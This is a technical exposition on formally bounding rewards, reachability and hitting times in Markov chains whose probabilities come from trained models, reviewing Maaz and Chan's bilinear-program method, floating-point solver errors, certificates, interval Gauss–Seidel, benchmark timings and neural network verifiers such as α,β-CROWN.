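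One test model has two rows of n states that lead away from a common start. In each state, the player chooses between two actions. The first leads to the next state or back to the start, each with probability 1/2. The second jumps to the end of one of the two rows, each with probability 1/2. The minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching the good end are 1/3 and 2/3. For large enough n, all nine solvers that use floating-point arithmetic return about 1/2 for the maximum. Gurobi is correct up to n = 18, and SoPlex, the best of the nine, is correct up to n = 34.

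The errors come from the solvers' tolerance. Moving from the start to the end of a row without being thrown back has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and both Gurobi and HiGHS, an open-source solver, fail once 2⁻ⁿ is less than about twice the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance tenfold adds only three or four to the largest n they can handle, so no tolerance is safe for every model. At 10⁻⁹, the tightest setting Gurobi accepts, both solvers are still wrong from n = 29.

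Hartmanns and colleagues designed this model to be difficult. On 80 more typical benchmarks, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, Gurobi returned 60 correct answers and one wrong one (a relative error above 0.1%). The remaining runs ended in errors or ran out of time. Gurobi gave no wrong answers at 10⁻⁹ and eight at 10⁻⁴. A tighter tolerance did not always help HiGHS, which gave no wrong answers at 10⁻⁶ but two at 10⁻⁷. One error in 61 answers is good for engineering software, but "formal" usually means that no answer is wrong.

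Solvers also sometimes wrongly declare a problem infeasible. *PDLP* (2025), which describes a solver for very large linear programs, reports that the solver did this on two of 49 test problems. A tighter tolerance fixed one error, and comparing a number in the infeasibility test with 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 0 fixed the other. In a threshold question, where infeasibility means that no input breaks the limit, an error like this would be a false proof that the limit holds.

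Verifiers of neural networks have failed in similar ways. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs for which a trained network violated what a verifier had proved about it, even though the verifier was of a kind that should settle every case correctly. A year later, Zombori and colleagues used the rounding errors of a mixed-integer solver to mislead a verifier built on it.

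Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not remove every problem, because the deployed network also rounds. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1, so the order of a sum can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently when it matches a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested was misled. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and rounding should rarely matter as much in an honestly trained regression. But the result shows that a bound proved in exact arithmetic does not automatically hold for the deployed network.

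One response is to verify the program code, including its rounding, but this is still difficult. *NeuroCodeBench 2.0* is a set of 912 such verification problems. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the tools tested settled only a minority of them within 15 minutes each, and that 3% of all verdicts were wrong.

### Checking the result

The witness is the easier half to check. The user converts the deployed model's outputs for that input to fractions and solves the chain with an exact engine. The true maximum is at least the resulting value, even if the solver made errors.

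A model checker can also supply a certificate, a short proof that a much simpler program can check. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues added this to Storm in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025). For an upper bound, the certificate is a vector u of probabilities that satisfies Qu + R1 ≤ u in every entry. At a load of 0.5, for example, u can be 0.358 for Working and 0.501 for Worn. The Worn row gives 0.6 · 0.501 + 0.2 = 0.5006 and the Working row gives 0.65 · 0.358 + 0.25 · 0.501 = 0.35795. Neither result exceeds the corresponding entry of u, so the failure probability at this load is at most 0.358.

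For a lower bound the inequalities are reversed, and 0.356 and 0.499 satisfy them. The certificate must also give each state a distance to the target, and it can assign a state a positive probability only if that distance is finite. This rules out the false solutions that arose when Retired had its own unknown. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, and generated the checker from that proof.

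Such a certificate covers one input, but the proven bound applies to all of X, so its certificate has to cover every part that the solver discarded. The hand calculation that led to 0.72 is an example for a single part. It consists of a few inequalities and instructions for adding them up, and anyone can repeat the addition in fractions without knowing how the solver found it. A full certificate would list the splits and give one such calculation for each final part.

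Hojny and colleagues write that virtually all mixed-integer solvers use floating-point arithmetic with tolerances and can't produce independently checkable certificates. SCIP 10, released in November 2025, is the first version of SCIP with an exact mode, which has no tolerances and can write a certificate of its search. According to SCIP's documentation, a formally verified program can check the certificate, although with the default settings a separate script first has to fill in the steps for some of the inequalities.

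The exact mode accepts only mixed-integer linear programs with rational data, which excludes the bilinear program and logistic functions. It covers chains whose varying probabilities all come from decision trees or random forests, and chains in which only the starting distribution depends on x, through trees, ReLU networks or linear regressions. For these models, the exact solver can already produce a bound with a checkable proof, if it is fast enough.

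Speed may be the obstacle to using exact solvers. In the comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues, the exact mode of SoPlex solved 10 of the 80 benchmarks within 15 minutes and the exact solver Z3 solved one, while Gurobi solved 45 to 47. Exact arithmetic may slow a solver less than this suggests, since SoPlex solved only 11 with floating-point arithmetic.

For a truly bilinear problem, the practical protection is a margin between the proven bound and the limit. After rescaling any very small probabilities, the margin should exceed the solver's tolerance times the longest expected number of steps or, for discounted reward, the tolerance divided by 1 − λ. Rerunning the problem with a tighter tolerance or a different solver is a useful test, but different solvers can make the same error, as the nine that returned 1/2 did.

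With only a few features, a second proof is possible without an optimisation solver. The five interval chains that established the machine's limit of 0.40 together cover every load from 0 to 1, and all their probabilities are simple fractions. A vector of the kind Chatterjee and colleagues use can certify the upper bound for each chain, which proves the limit without rounding.

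## Narrowing the variables before the solve

McCormick's inequalities for a product need a lower and an upper limit for both factors. Each probability has the limits 0 and 1, but the bilinear program sets no limits on the value vector v, and without them the inequalities for a·v₁ don't exist. A solver can try to derive limits on its own. Maaz and Chan calculate them beforehand, using facts about Markov chains that a general solver doesn't know. Their Algorithm 1 has five steps:

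1. Find the smallest and largest value of every learned parameter over X.
2. Carry these ranges through the affine equations to π, P and r.
3. Derive a first range for every entry of v from the range of the rewards.
4. Tighten the ranges for v with interval Gauss–Seidel, an iterative method for linear systems whose coefficients are known only to lie in ranges.
5. Solve the full bilinear program with all these ranges added as constraints.

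The extra constraints leave the maximum unchanged as long as each range contains every value that its variable takes over X. They then remove only points that no input produces, which makes the linear problems inside the search tighter. A range that is too narrow would remove real inputs, so any error in the first four steps must make the ranges wider.

### Ranges for the probabilities

Step 1 solves two small optimisation problems per learned output, one for its minimum and one for its maximum. The machine has two outputs, a and b, so there are four problems, which give ranges of 0.1 to 0.4 for a and 0.1 to 0.3 for b. These problems contain the learned model and the feature set but not the chain, so they have no products of probabilities and values. For trees, ReLU networks and linear regressions, they are mixed-integer linear programs. For a logistic regression, it is enough to find the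 smallest and largest linear scores, because the logistic function always rises with the score.

For a large network, even a small problem of this kind can take hours. If the solver runs out of time while maximising a, later steps should use its proven bound. The best value found so far may be too low, and step 5 would then exclude every input with a higher a. The problems are independent, so they can run in parallel.

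Step 2 computes an upper and a lower limit for every affine formula. For the upper limit, it uses the upper limit of each parameter with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each parameter with a negative one. For the lower limit, it swaps the two. For the machine, this gives the same ranges for the staying probabilities as in the interval chain, 0.5 to 0.8 for Working and 0.5 to 0.7 for Worn.

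These ranges are exact because each formula contains a single parameter. With two or more, the rule can combine values that never occur together. Suppose one model predicts a failure probability between 0.2 and 0.6, another predicts a retirement probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the two always add up to 0.9. The probability of staying in service is 0.1 at every input, but the rule gives a range from −0.3 to 0.5, which becomes 0 to 0.5 because a probability can't be negative. Solving two more small problems, to minimise and maximise the staying probability itself over X, would give exactly 0.1.

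### A first range for the values

For discounted reward, the first range for v follows from the inverse of I − λP, because v is this inverse times r. Every row of P sums to 1, so P times a column of ones is again a column of ones. This means that

(I − λP)1 = (1 − λ)1.

Multiplying both sides by the inverse and dividing by 1 − λ gives

(I − λP)⁻¹1 = 1/(1 − λ) · 1.

The left side lists the row sums of the inverse, so each row sum is 1/(1 − λ). Maaz and Chan reach the same result through the series I + λP + λ²P² + …. Every power of P has rows that sum to 1, so each row of the series sums to 1 + λ + λ² + …, which is 1/(1 − λ). The series also shows that the inverse has no negative entries.

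Each entry of v is therefore a weighted sum of the rewards, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1/(1 − λ). The sum is largest if all the weight falls on the highest possible reward and smallest if it all falls on the lowest:

r_min/(1 − λ) ≤ v ≤ r_max/(1 − λ).

The reward is between 0 and 1 per step, so with λ = 0.9 the machine's value lies between 0 and 10. The value would be 10 if the machine stayed in Working forever. The true maximum is lower, at 3.86, because every machine eventually wears out or retires.

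Reachability and hitting time have no discount, so the argument uses the row sums of Q instead. If no row of Q sums to more than α, the chain stays among the transient states with probability at most α in each step, and the expected number of steps there is at most 1 + α + α² + …, or 1/(1 − α). Maaz and Chan propose using the software's cap on the row sums, 1 − 10⁻⁶, as α, which gives the hitting time an upper limit of a million steps. For reachability, their corollary multiplies 1/(1 − α) by the largest one-step probability of entering the target. For the machine this probability is 0.3, so the upper limit on its failure probability is 300,000.

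A probability is at most 1, but the printed corollary doesn't use this. Replacing 300,000 with 1 takes no computation and is always valid.

The limit on hitting time is also easy to improve. The machine's Working row in Q always sums to 0.9 and its Worn row to at most 0.7, so α can be 0.9 and the time in service is at most 10 steps. To find α in general, the modeller can maximise each row sum over X, in the same way as the learned parameters. Adding the separate upper limits for the Working row, 0.8 for staying and 0.4 for wearing out, doesn't work because it gives 1.2, and α must be below 1.

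### Interval Gauss–Seidel

The first range is the same for every state. Step 4 tells the states apart. Ordinary Gauss–Seidel solves a linear system by rewriting row i as a formula for the i-th unknown, inserting the current estimates of the others, and repeating. For discounted reward the formula is

vᵢ = (rᵢ + λ · Σ Pᵢⱼvⱼ) / (1 − λPᵢᵢ),

where the sum runs over all states j other than i. The interval version inserts ranges instead of numbers, calculates the smallest and largest possible result, and keeps only the part that also lies in the previous range for vᵢ. Each row uses the ranges already improved in the current sweep. The denominator never reaches zero, since λ is below 1.

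For the machine's failure probability, there is no discount, and the Worn row is (1 − stay)·v₂ = b, where "stay" is the probability of remaining in the same state. Since 1 − stay lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, v₂ lies between 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.3/0.3 = 1.

In the Working row, (1 − stay)·v₁ = a·v₂. The factor 1 − stay lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and a·v₂ lies between 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02 and 0.4 · 1 = 0.4. So v₁ lies between 0.04 and 2, or at most 1 if we cap it there. Further sweeps don't change these bounds. The true range is 0.267 to 0.360, but the method has barely narrowed the interval [0, 1].

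The loss comes from ignoring that each row sums to 1. The upper limit for a Worn machine uses a failure probability of 0.3 in the numerator and a staying probability of 0.7 in the denominator, which add up to 1.2 with the fixed retirement probability of 0.2. Maaz and Chan follow the account of Gauss–Seidel in Horáček's doctoral thesis, *Interval linear and nonlinear systems* (2019), which states that each coefficient in an interval system can vary independently. An interval Markov chain also ignores x, but its rows must sum to 1.

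The difference is visible in all three quantities for a machine that starts in Working:

| Quantity | First range | After Gauss–Seidel | Interval chain | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0 to 1 | 0.04 to 1 | 0.167 to 0.480 | 0.267 to 0.360 |
| Steps in service | 0 to 10 | 2.40 to 10 | 3.60 to 6.67 | 4.54 to 6.00 |
| Discounted reward, λ = 0.9 | 0 to 10 | 1.97 to 5.31 | 2.41 to 4.01 | 2.70 to 3.86 |

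Gauss–Seidel helps most with discounted reward, where it cuts the first range to a third of its width. For the time in service, Gauss–Seidel alone gives an upper limit of 11.67 steps, which is worse than the 10 steps from the row sums.

Narrower ranges for the probabilities reduce the loss. For loads between 0.25 and 0.5, a lies between 0.175 and 0.25 and b between 0.2 and 0.25, and Gauss–Seidel gives bounds of 0.222 and 0.568 on the failure probability. The true range over these loads is still much narrower, from 0.354 to 0.360. In Maaz and Chan's tests, step 4 saved no time.

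### When the box is the tightest possible

Maaz and Chan give a condition under which Gauss–Seidel converges to the hull, the tightest box around all solutions of the interval system. According to Horáček, computing the hull is NP-hard in general but easy for some classes of matrices, including M-matrices.

*Understanding and Using Interval Analysis* (Hladík, 2022) defines an M-matrix as a square matrix that has no positive entries off the diagonal and whose inverse has no negative entries. I − λP has this form for any transition matrix P. But an interval matrix also contains matrices whose rows don't sum to 1, and for these the inverse of I − λP may have negative entries or not exist.

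An interval matrix qualifies under Theorem 4.4 in Maaz and Chan's paper when the spectral radius of P_max, the matrix of upper limits for the transition probabilities, is at most 1/λ. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues, and it determines whether the powers of the matrix grow or shrink. Checking P_max is enough because lowering entries of a nonnegative matrix never raises its spectral radius.

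The radius of P_max must be strictly below 1/λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a two-state chain has an upper limit of 1 on all four probabilities. The radius of P_max is then 2, exactly 1/λ. But I − λP_max has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which add up to zero, so it has no inverse and isn't an M-matrix. The interval system has arbitrarily large solutions, so no finite box contains them all. The strict condition follows from a theorem in Hladík's book, which states that for a nonnegative matrix A, the inverse of I − A exists and is nonnegative exactly when the radius of A is below 1.

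Maaz and Chan also suggest a radius below 1 as a case in which the condition holds, but this can't occur if the limits admit any Markov chain. Every transition matrix P within the limits has rows that sum to 1, so it has an eigenvalue of 1. P_max is at least as large as P in every entry, so its radius is at least 1 too.

The useful cases therefore lie between 1 and 1/λ. A simple sufficient test is that the upper limits in every row sum to less than 1/λ. At λ = 0.97, the discount in Maaz and Chan's experiments, each sum must be less than about 1.031. In a row with two possible successors, the sum exceeds 1 by the width of the range for either probability, so a probability that varies between 0.40 and 0.44 over X fails the test. For a health model with daily steps and a λ of 0.99992, even a variation of 0.01 percentage points fails it.

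A chain can fail the row test and still meet the theorem's condition. The machine's upper limits for Working are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 1.3, above 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. But the machine never returns to a state it has left, so P_max has only zeros below the diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0.8, 0.7, 1 and 1. Its spectral radius is therefore 1, which is below 1.11, so the condition holds. The same argument applies to any chain that only moves forward, such as a model of a disease that never improves.

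The range of 1.97 to 5.31 for the machine's discounted reward is therefore the hull. It is wider than the 2.41 to 4.01 from an interval chain because the hull covers all matrices within the limits, including those whose rows don't sum to 1. For reachability, the condition is that the radius of Q_max is below 1. It is 0.8 here, so the method can return the tightest box for the failure probability, but that box extends from 0.04 to 2 because it also covers matrices whose rows don't sum to 1.

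If the condition holds and no reward is negative, we can also find the hull without iterating. Its upper end is the solution of the ordinary linear system with P_max and the highest rewards, and its lower end is the solution with the lowest probabilities and rewards.

### A correction to the paper's example

Maaz and Chan illustrate the theorem in Example 4.5 with a two-state chain and λ = 0.97, but the printed numbers are inconsistent. With the printed rewards, the formula from step 3 puts both values between 0 and 100/0.03 = 3,333.33. The example instead gives a first upper limit of 6,666.67, which corresponds to a highest reward of 200. It also gives lower bounds above 0, which the printed rewards don't support.

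The results fit if the reward in state 1 lies between 0 and 100 and the reward in state 2 between 50 and 200, so the error is probably a misprint in the inputs. If the printed rewards were correct, the upper limit would only be loose, but lower bounds above 0 could exclude real inputs from step 5.

Even with the corrected rewards, the tightened bounds aren't the hull. The second variant's upper bounds, 4,694.80 for state 1 and 3,746.86 for state 2, are the values after ten sweeps that skip the comparison with the previous range. With the comparison, ten sweeps give about 4,503 and 3,614. The bounds converge to 4,132.31 and 3,355.27, but each sweep removes only about a fifth of the remaining distance. All of these bounds are valid for the interval system, and stopping early only makes the box larger.

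A more serious problem is that the limits on the transition probabilities can exclude every Markov chain. In the second variant, the upper limits are 0.6 and 0.5 for state 1, and 0.3 and 0.6 for state 2. The probabilities in state 2's row can total at most 0.9, so they cannot sum to 1. The spectral radius of P_max is 0.987, and a value below 1 is possible only when the box contains no Markov chain. The theorem's condition still holds, but the full program in step 5 would have no solution.

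The smallest change that makes the variant valid is to raise state 2's limit on the probability of moving to state 1 from 0.3 to 0.4. State 2 then moves to state 1 with probability exactly 0.4 and stays put with probability 0.6. If state 1 stays put with probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the spectral radius rises to 1.047, above 1/λ = 1.031, so the condition now fails.

Gauss–Seidel then makes no progress on the upper bounds. With both values at 6,666.67, the formula for state 1 gives 7,974, which is a looser bound, and the formula for state 2 gives 6,666.67 again. In larger chains too, all upper bounds keep their values from step 3 if the rewards are nonnegative and the upper limits in every row sum to at least 1/λ.

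### Using the row sums

The interval-chain iteration can replace step 4. For discounted reward, each round also multiplies the best average by λ and adds the highest possible reward. The iteration considers only rows that sum to 1, so each round multiplies the distance to the final bound by at most λ. This holds for any spectral radius of P_max, so the method needs no M-matrix condition.

For the repaired example, state 2 has the higher value, so state 1's best row moves there with the largest allowed probability, 0.5. The upper bounds are the solution of

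v₁ = 100 + 0.97·(0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂) and v₂ = 200 + 0.97·(0.4v₁ + 0.6v₂),

which is 5,124 for state 1 and 5,234 for state 2, compared with 6,667 for both from Gauss–Seidel. The lower bounds are 802 and 864. Starting from 6,667, the iteration takes about 240 rounds to come within 1 of the upper bounds, which is still cheap compared with the optimisation problems in step 1. Stopping earlier also gives valid upper bounds, because the values only fall.

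For the machine, the state elimination formula, a/(a + 0.1) · b/(b + 0.2), already uses the row sums, and substituting the limits of a and b gives the interval chain's range directly. Gauss–Seidel doesn't give this range because it treats the a in the numerator and the a in the denominator as two different numbers.

The ranges determine how good the first linear problem of the spatial search is. For the machine's failure probability, with the load free between 0 and 1, its bounds are:

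| Source of the ranges for v | Working | Worn | First proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed corollary only | 0 to 300,000 | 0 to 300,000 | 2.00 |
| Corollary, then Gauss–Seidel | 0.04 to 2 | 0.2 to 1 | 1.02 |
| Cap at 1, then Gauss–Seidel | 0.04 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.72 |
| Interval-chain iteration | 0.167 to 0.480 | 0.333 to 0.600 | 0.433 |

The first two bounds are too loose to constrain a probability. The third, 0.72, is the same as the bound from the cap alone. Only the interval chain's ranges give a bound close to the true maximum of 0.360 before the search starts splitting. Gurobi also tightens ranges itself before and during the search, so its first bound may be lower than any of these.

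The bound of 0.433 is already below the interval chain's 0.480, because the linear problem ties a and b to the same load. If we make 0.433 the new upper limit for v₁ and solve the linear problem again, the bound falls to 0.422. Repeating this step brings it down to about 0.419. To tighten the bound further, the search has to split the range of loads.

The solver does this in step 5, where x is part of the problem and ties the rows together again. The earlier steps compute the ranges as if the rows were independent, but that only affects where the search begins. Loose ranges slow the search but don't loosen the final answer if the solver finishes. If it stops early, the looseness remains in the proven bound.

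Checking a threshold may not require the full search. The interval chain is not enough to determine whether the machine meets a limit of 0.45, but the first linear problem is. Splitting is necessary only for limits closer to the true maximum.

Rounding can also make a range too narrow. If the solver in step 1 returns 0.399999 as the largest a because of its tolerance, and step 5 enforces that number strictly, the program excludes the highest loads. Interval arithmetic software avoids this problem in steps 2 to 4 by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. For the ranges from step 1, the modeller can widen each side by slightly more than the solver's tolerance, which barely affects the speed of the search.

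## Measured solve times and model sizes

Computing ranges for every variable takes time, and only measurement can show whether the ranges shorten the final solve by at least as much. Maaz and Chan compared their full procedure with Gurobi solving the same bilinear program directly, without the added ranges.

### The test problems

Every problem involved the total discounted reward with λ = 0.97 and five features, each ranging from −1 to 1. For each setting, the experimenters drew ten random instances and trained new models on 10,000 synthetic data points with normally distributed features. The regression target was a random linear function of the features plus noise. For the classifiers, the probability of a "yes" label was the logistic function of such a linear score. Only about 15% of the training points fall within the allowed feature ranges, so some leaves of a deep tree may cover no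 allowed input.

In every chain, a regression model predicts the reward in state 1, and state i earns that reward divided by i. One classifier predicts the probability of starting in state 1 rather than state 2. For each learned row of P, another classifier predicts the probability of staying in the current state rather than moving to the next. Rows without a model assign equal probability to every state.

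| Series | What varies | Learned models |
|---|---|---|
| States | 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 states | One linear and two logistic regressions |
| Models | 3 to 21 models, 20 states | One linear regression, the rest logistic |
| Trees | Depth 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8, 20 states | Three decision trees |
| Networks | One or two hidden layers of 5, 10, 15 or 20 units, 20 states | Three ReLU networks |

All runs used Gurobi 12.0.0 on a six-core desktop processor, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per problem. Both methods ran without presolve, the stage in which a solver simplifies a problem before searching. The times for Maaz and Chan's method include solving the small optimisation problems that come before the final one. According to the *markovml* repository, repeating all the experiments takes several days, while a reduced version takes a couple of minutes and shows at least a tenfold speed-up.

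### Solve times

The method was faster than direct solving in all four series, and its time grew more slowly as the problems got larger. With trees of depth 6, it took 0.7 seconds on average, compared with 82.1 seconds for direct solving. At depth 8 the times were 1.7 and 665.3 seconds, a 391-fold difference, and on some instances the speed-up reached a factor of 1,000.

Direct solving timed out on all 80 instances (ten for each of eight network sizes) without proving a maximum, even for networks with a single hidden layer of five units. These runs took almost 27 hours in total. Maaz and Chan's method solved every instance with one hidden layer and most of those with two, but it often timed out on networks with two hidden layers of 20 units.

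These averages are geometric means over solved instances only. Leaving out the timeouts makes direct solving look faster than it was at depth 8, so the true speed-up there is probably larger. For the largest networks, the averages leave out instances that Maaz and Chan's method failed to solve, which makes their method look faster than it was.

### Which step made the difference

To find out where the speed-up comes from, Maaz and Chan repeated the depth-8 experiment with parts of the procedure removed. Removing a step also removed all later ones, so the runs form a sequence:

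| Steps before the final solve | Mean time in seconds | Solved out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct solving) | 710.79 | 6 |
| Ranges for the learned outputs | 292.36 | 8 |
| The same, plus ranges for π, P and r | 282.42 | 7 |
| The same, plus the first range for v | 1.85 | 10 |
| The same, plus interval Gauss–Seidel | 1.89 | 10 |

Ranges for the learned outputs cut the solve time by a little more than half. The first range for v then reduced it by a factor of 153, and Gauss–Seidel saved no time.

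The first range is very crude. If the rewards run from −3 to 3, it allows values from −100 to 100, and McCormick's inequalities can be off by up to 50 for the product of a probability and a value. Splitting the range reduces this error. This would not work with an infinite range, because at least one part would still be infinite.

A general solver would have difficulty finding these limits itself, because the equation for one state limits its value only if the other values already have limits, and in a chain with uniform rows nearly every value depends on all the others. Maaz and Chan's argument avoids this circularity by using the row sums of the whole inverse matrix. Direct solving with Gurobi was probably so slow because it did not use this property of Markov chains.

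Anyone who writes such a program for discounted reward can therefore add the two limits by hand, without markovml. If the rewards are fixed numbers, this takes no optimisation. The experiment doesn't show whether the limits on v would be enough by themselves, because no run used them without the ranges for P.

This run is also weak evidence of how Gauss–Seidel performs on harder problems. It took under two seconds in total, including at least six small optimisation problems, so there was almost no time to save. A fairer test would use two-layer networks, where the method runs out of time.

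### How far the results carry

The chains in three of the four series are simpler than their size suggests. Only the first row of P is learned, so the features affect the total reward through just three numbers: the reward ρ in state 1, the probability q of starting there and the probability p of staying there. Since p appears in a single row, the total reward always has the form

ρ · (c₀ + c₁p + c₂q + c₃pq) / (d₀ + d₁p),

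where the c's and d's are constants. This formula is no longer for 200 states than for five. State elimination would work well here. The series on the number of states therefore mostly tests how the solver copes with a large system of fixed numbers.

The experiments that vary the number of models are harder, since up to 19 of the 20 rows are learned. But a learned row only allows the chain to stay or move forward, so when all 19 are learned, the values can be computed one at a time from the last state back to the first, with one division each. No experiment has a learned row that sends the chain back to an earlier state, as a repair or a patient's recovery would.

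Maaz and Chan compared their method only with Gurobi, not with Storm, PRISM or any other tool for interval or parametric chains. Such tools can't take a trained model as input, but they could have analysed the chain after the first step found the ranges of p, q and ρ. Their bounds would be looser because they would treat the three numbers as independent, and the paper doesn't show how much looser the bounds would be or how much faster the computation would run.

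Switching presolve off also weakens the Gurobi baseline. Maaz and Chan's program makes every entry of P a variable, so with 200 states the equation for v contains 40,000 products. Only two of them contain a probability that varies. Presolve would normally substitute the constant probabilities and remove the other products. It might still have missed the limits on v, but the experiments don't show whether it would have, and Maaz and Chan give no reason for turning it off. The 391-fold speed-up was measured with presolve off, so a user who leaves it on could see a smaller gain.

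All the timings are for discounted reward, where the initial range for v is at most 33.3 times as wide as the range of rewards. For hitting times, markovml's default upper limit is a million steps. A range that wide may help the solver much less, but no experiment tests this. The same concern applies to discount factors close to 1.

### Network sizes that specialised verifiers handle

The largest test problems contain three networks of 40 ReLU units each. Maaz and Chan call this their method's main limitation and relate it to the known hardness of verifying neural networks. But that hardness result is for the worst case, and specialised verifiers routinely handle larger networks.

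*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of the annual competition. Each question consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool must either prove the condition or find a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network | Questions | Most solved by one tool |
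|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 ReLU units | 186 | 186 |
| Cersyve, safety of control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 weights | 12 | 12 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 30 | 128 ReLU units | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | up to 150,528 | 138 million weights | 18 | 18 |
| Challenging certified training, image classification | whole images | six convolutional networks | 60 | 38 |

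A network's number of weights can be a poor guide to its solve time. The image benchmarks cover only small changes to one picture, so most ReLU units stay on or stay off, which makes them easy to handle. A Markov chain's feature set is usually much larger, such as all patients over 65, so more units can switch.

ACAS Xu is the closest match to Maaz and Chan's problems, with five inputs and more than twice as many units as their largest instances. α,β-CROWN (the competition winner), PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 questions, taking at most 116 seconds per question. All three tools had a graphics processor, which Maaz and Chan didn't use. The tool nnenum solved 183 questions without one, but the judges rejected one of its other answers.

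The comparison is limited because a competition question is easier than a Markov problem. It needs only a yes or no answer, while Maaz and Chan prove a maximum. Their problem also combines three networks, turns the scores of two of them into probabilities and multiplies the results by v. Still, 120 ReLU units alone shouldn't take 20 minutes, so the general-purpose encoding or its combination with the products is probably the main reason the solve is slow.

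### Connecting a verifier to the chain

Maaz and Chan suggest integrating α,β-CROWN as future work. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that this verifier bounds a neural network's output between two linear functions of the input. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the input set and bounds the output on each part. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at the same time.

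The simplest use of a verification tool is in the first step of Maaz and Chan's procedure, which needs a range for every learned output. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes the standard query. The user supplies the network, a box of inputs, a candidate set for the outputs and a time limit, and the tool returns "true", "false" or "unknown". For a learned probability, a "true" for the candidate range 0.1 to 0.4 would give the range that the first step needs. Boxes can be inconvenient, because a feature set such as "under 18 or over 65" needs two of them and a set with slanted sides has to be enclosed in a larger box.

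A verifier can also tighten the hidden-unit ranges that the ReLU constraints need. α,β-CROWN already does this for smaller networks, passing its ranges to a mixed-integer program. But both uses leave the networks inside the final bilinear program. Maaz and Chan report only total times, so it's unclear how much of the 1,200 seconds either use would save.

Moving the whole problem into the verifier is harder because the equation v = λPv + r defines v in terms of itself. Li and colleagues show that α,β-CROWN can bound any function that a computer evaluates in a fixed sequence of steps, including arithmetic on a network's outputs, but this equation isn't such a sequence. One workaround is to start from the first range for v and apply the equation repeatedly, but with λ = 0.97 it takes 227 rounds to shrink the range to a thousandth of its width. Every round also adds products, and the errors in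 bounding them can build up.

Another option is to replace v with a fixed vector u, which removes the products, as in the certificates that Chatterjee and colleagues added to Storm. For discounted reward, the condition is r(x) + λP(x)u ≤ u. If it holds at every x in some part of X, u is an upper bound on v throughout that part. The left side is then a weighted sum of learned outputs, which network verifiers bound well. The sum may include several networks, which VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for stating questions, allows.

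Take the machine's failure probability at loads from 0.25 to 0.5, and let u be 0.40 for Working and 0.56 for Worn. The two conditions are

- (0.9 − a)·0.40 + a·0.56 ≤ 0.40, which holds if a ≤ 0.25
- (0.8 − b)·0.56 + b ≤ 0.56, which holds if b ≤ 0.254.

The learned model returns at most 0.25 for both a and b at these loads, so the failure probability is at most 0.40. If two neural networks predicted a and b, a verifier could check the same two inequalities for networks of any size it can handle.

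One vector u has to work for every load in the part, which loses precision because each row can have its own worst load, as in an interval chain. The method has to split X to recover that precision, and with five features the number of parts can grow quickly.

Linear enclosures avoid some of this splitting because they keep the outputs' dependence on x. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) does this for control systems with CROWN, the bounding method behind α,β-CROWN. It gives the lower and upper bounds the same slope, so each network output is a linear function of the input plus a bounded error, which a separate analysis then uses. In a Markov chain, the same approach would replace a network and its 0/1 variables with one linear expression per output. The products with v would remain, but the solver would no longer have to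 search through the network's units. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a tool that connects a network verifier to a Markov chain with learned parameters.

Such a tool would also inherit the verifier's mistakes. In the competition's main track, the judges rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN, but none from PyRAT or Vibecheck.

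## Chains in which a neural network supplies every step

In Maaz and Chan's problems, the learned model runs once, on x, and its outputs fix the whole transition matrix. In other systems, a neural network runs on the current state at every step. A robot's controller takes the robot's position as input before each movement, and a language model takes the text so far before adding each word. The network can return different probabilities in every state, so no short list of learned parameters determines the chain.

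When the chain has few states, a program can run the network once per state, write the outputs into P, and apply ordinary exact model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) uses this method for controllers that choose their actions at random. The method doesn't work for physical systems, which have infinitely many states, or for text, which can continue in more ways than any computer can store.

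### Controllers with continuous states

A controller's policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for good outcomes.

Suppose the machine has a wear level w from 0 to 1 instead of the states Working and Worn. In each step, the controller runs it either hard, which adds 0.4 to w, or gently, which adds 0.1. The machine fails when w reaches 1. A network takes w as input and returns the probability of running hard, here p(w) = 0.8 − 0.6w. We want the highest probability of failure within two steps over all starting values of w between 0.1 and 0.4.

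A failure requires two hard steps in a row and a starting w of at least 0.2. The failure probability is then p(w) · p(w + 0.4), which falls as w rises, so the worst start is w = 0.2, with a failure probability of 0.68 · 0.44 = 0.299.

For a trained network and more steps, there is no such shortcut. Bacci and Parker's *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the probability region by region instead:

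1. Enclose the starting states in a region and compute limits on the network's action probabilities there. For w between 0.1 and 0.4, p lies between 0.56 and 0.74.
2. Move the whole region according to each action. A hard step leads to wear between 0.5 and 0.8.
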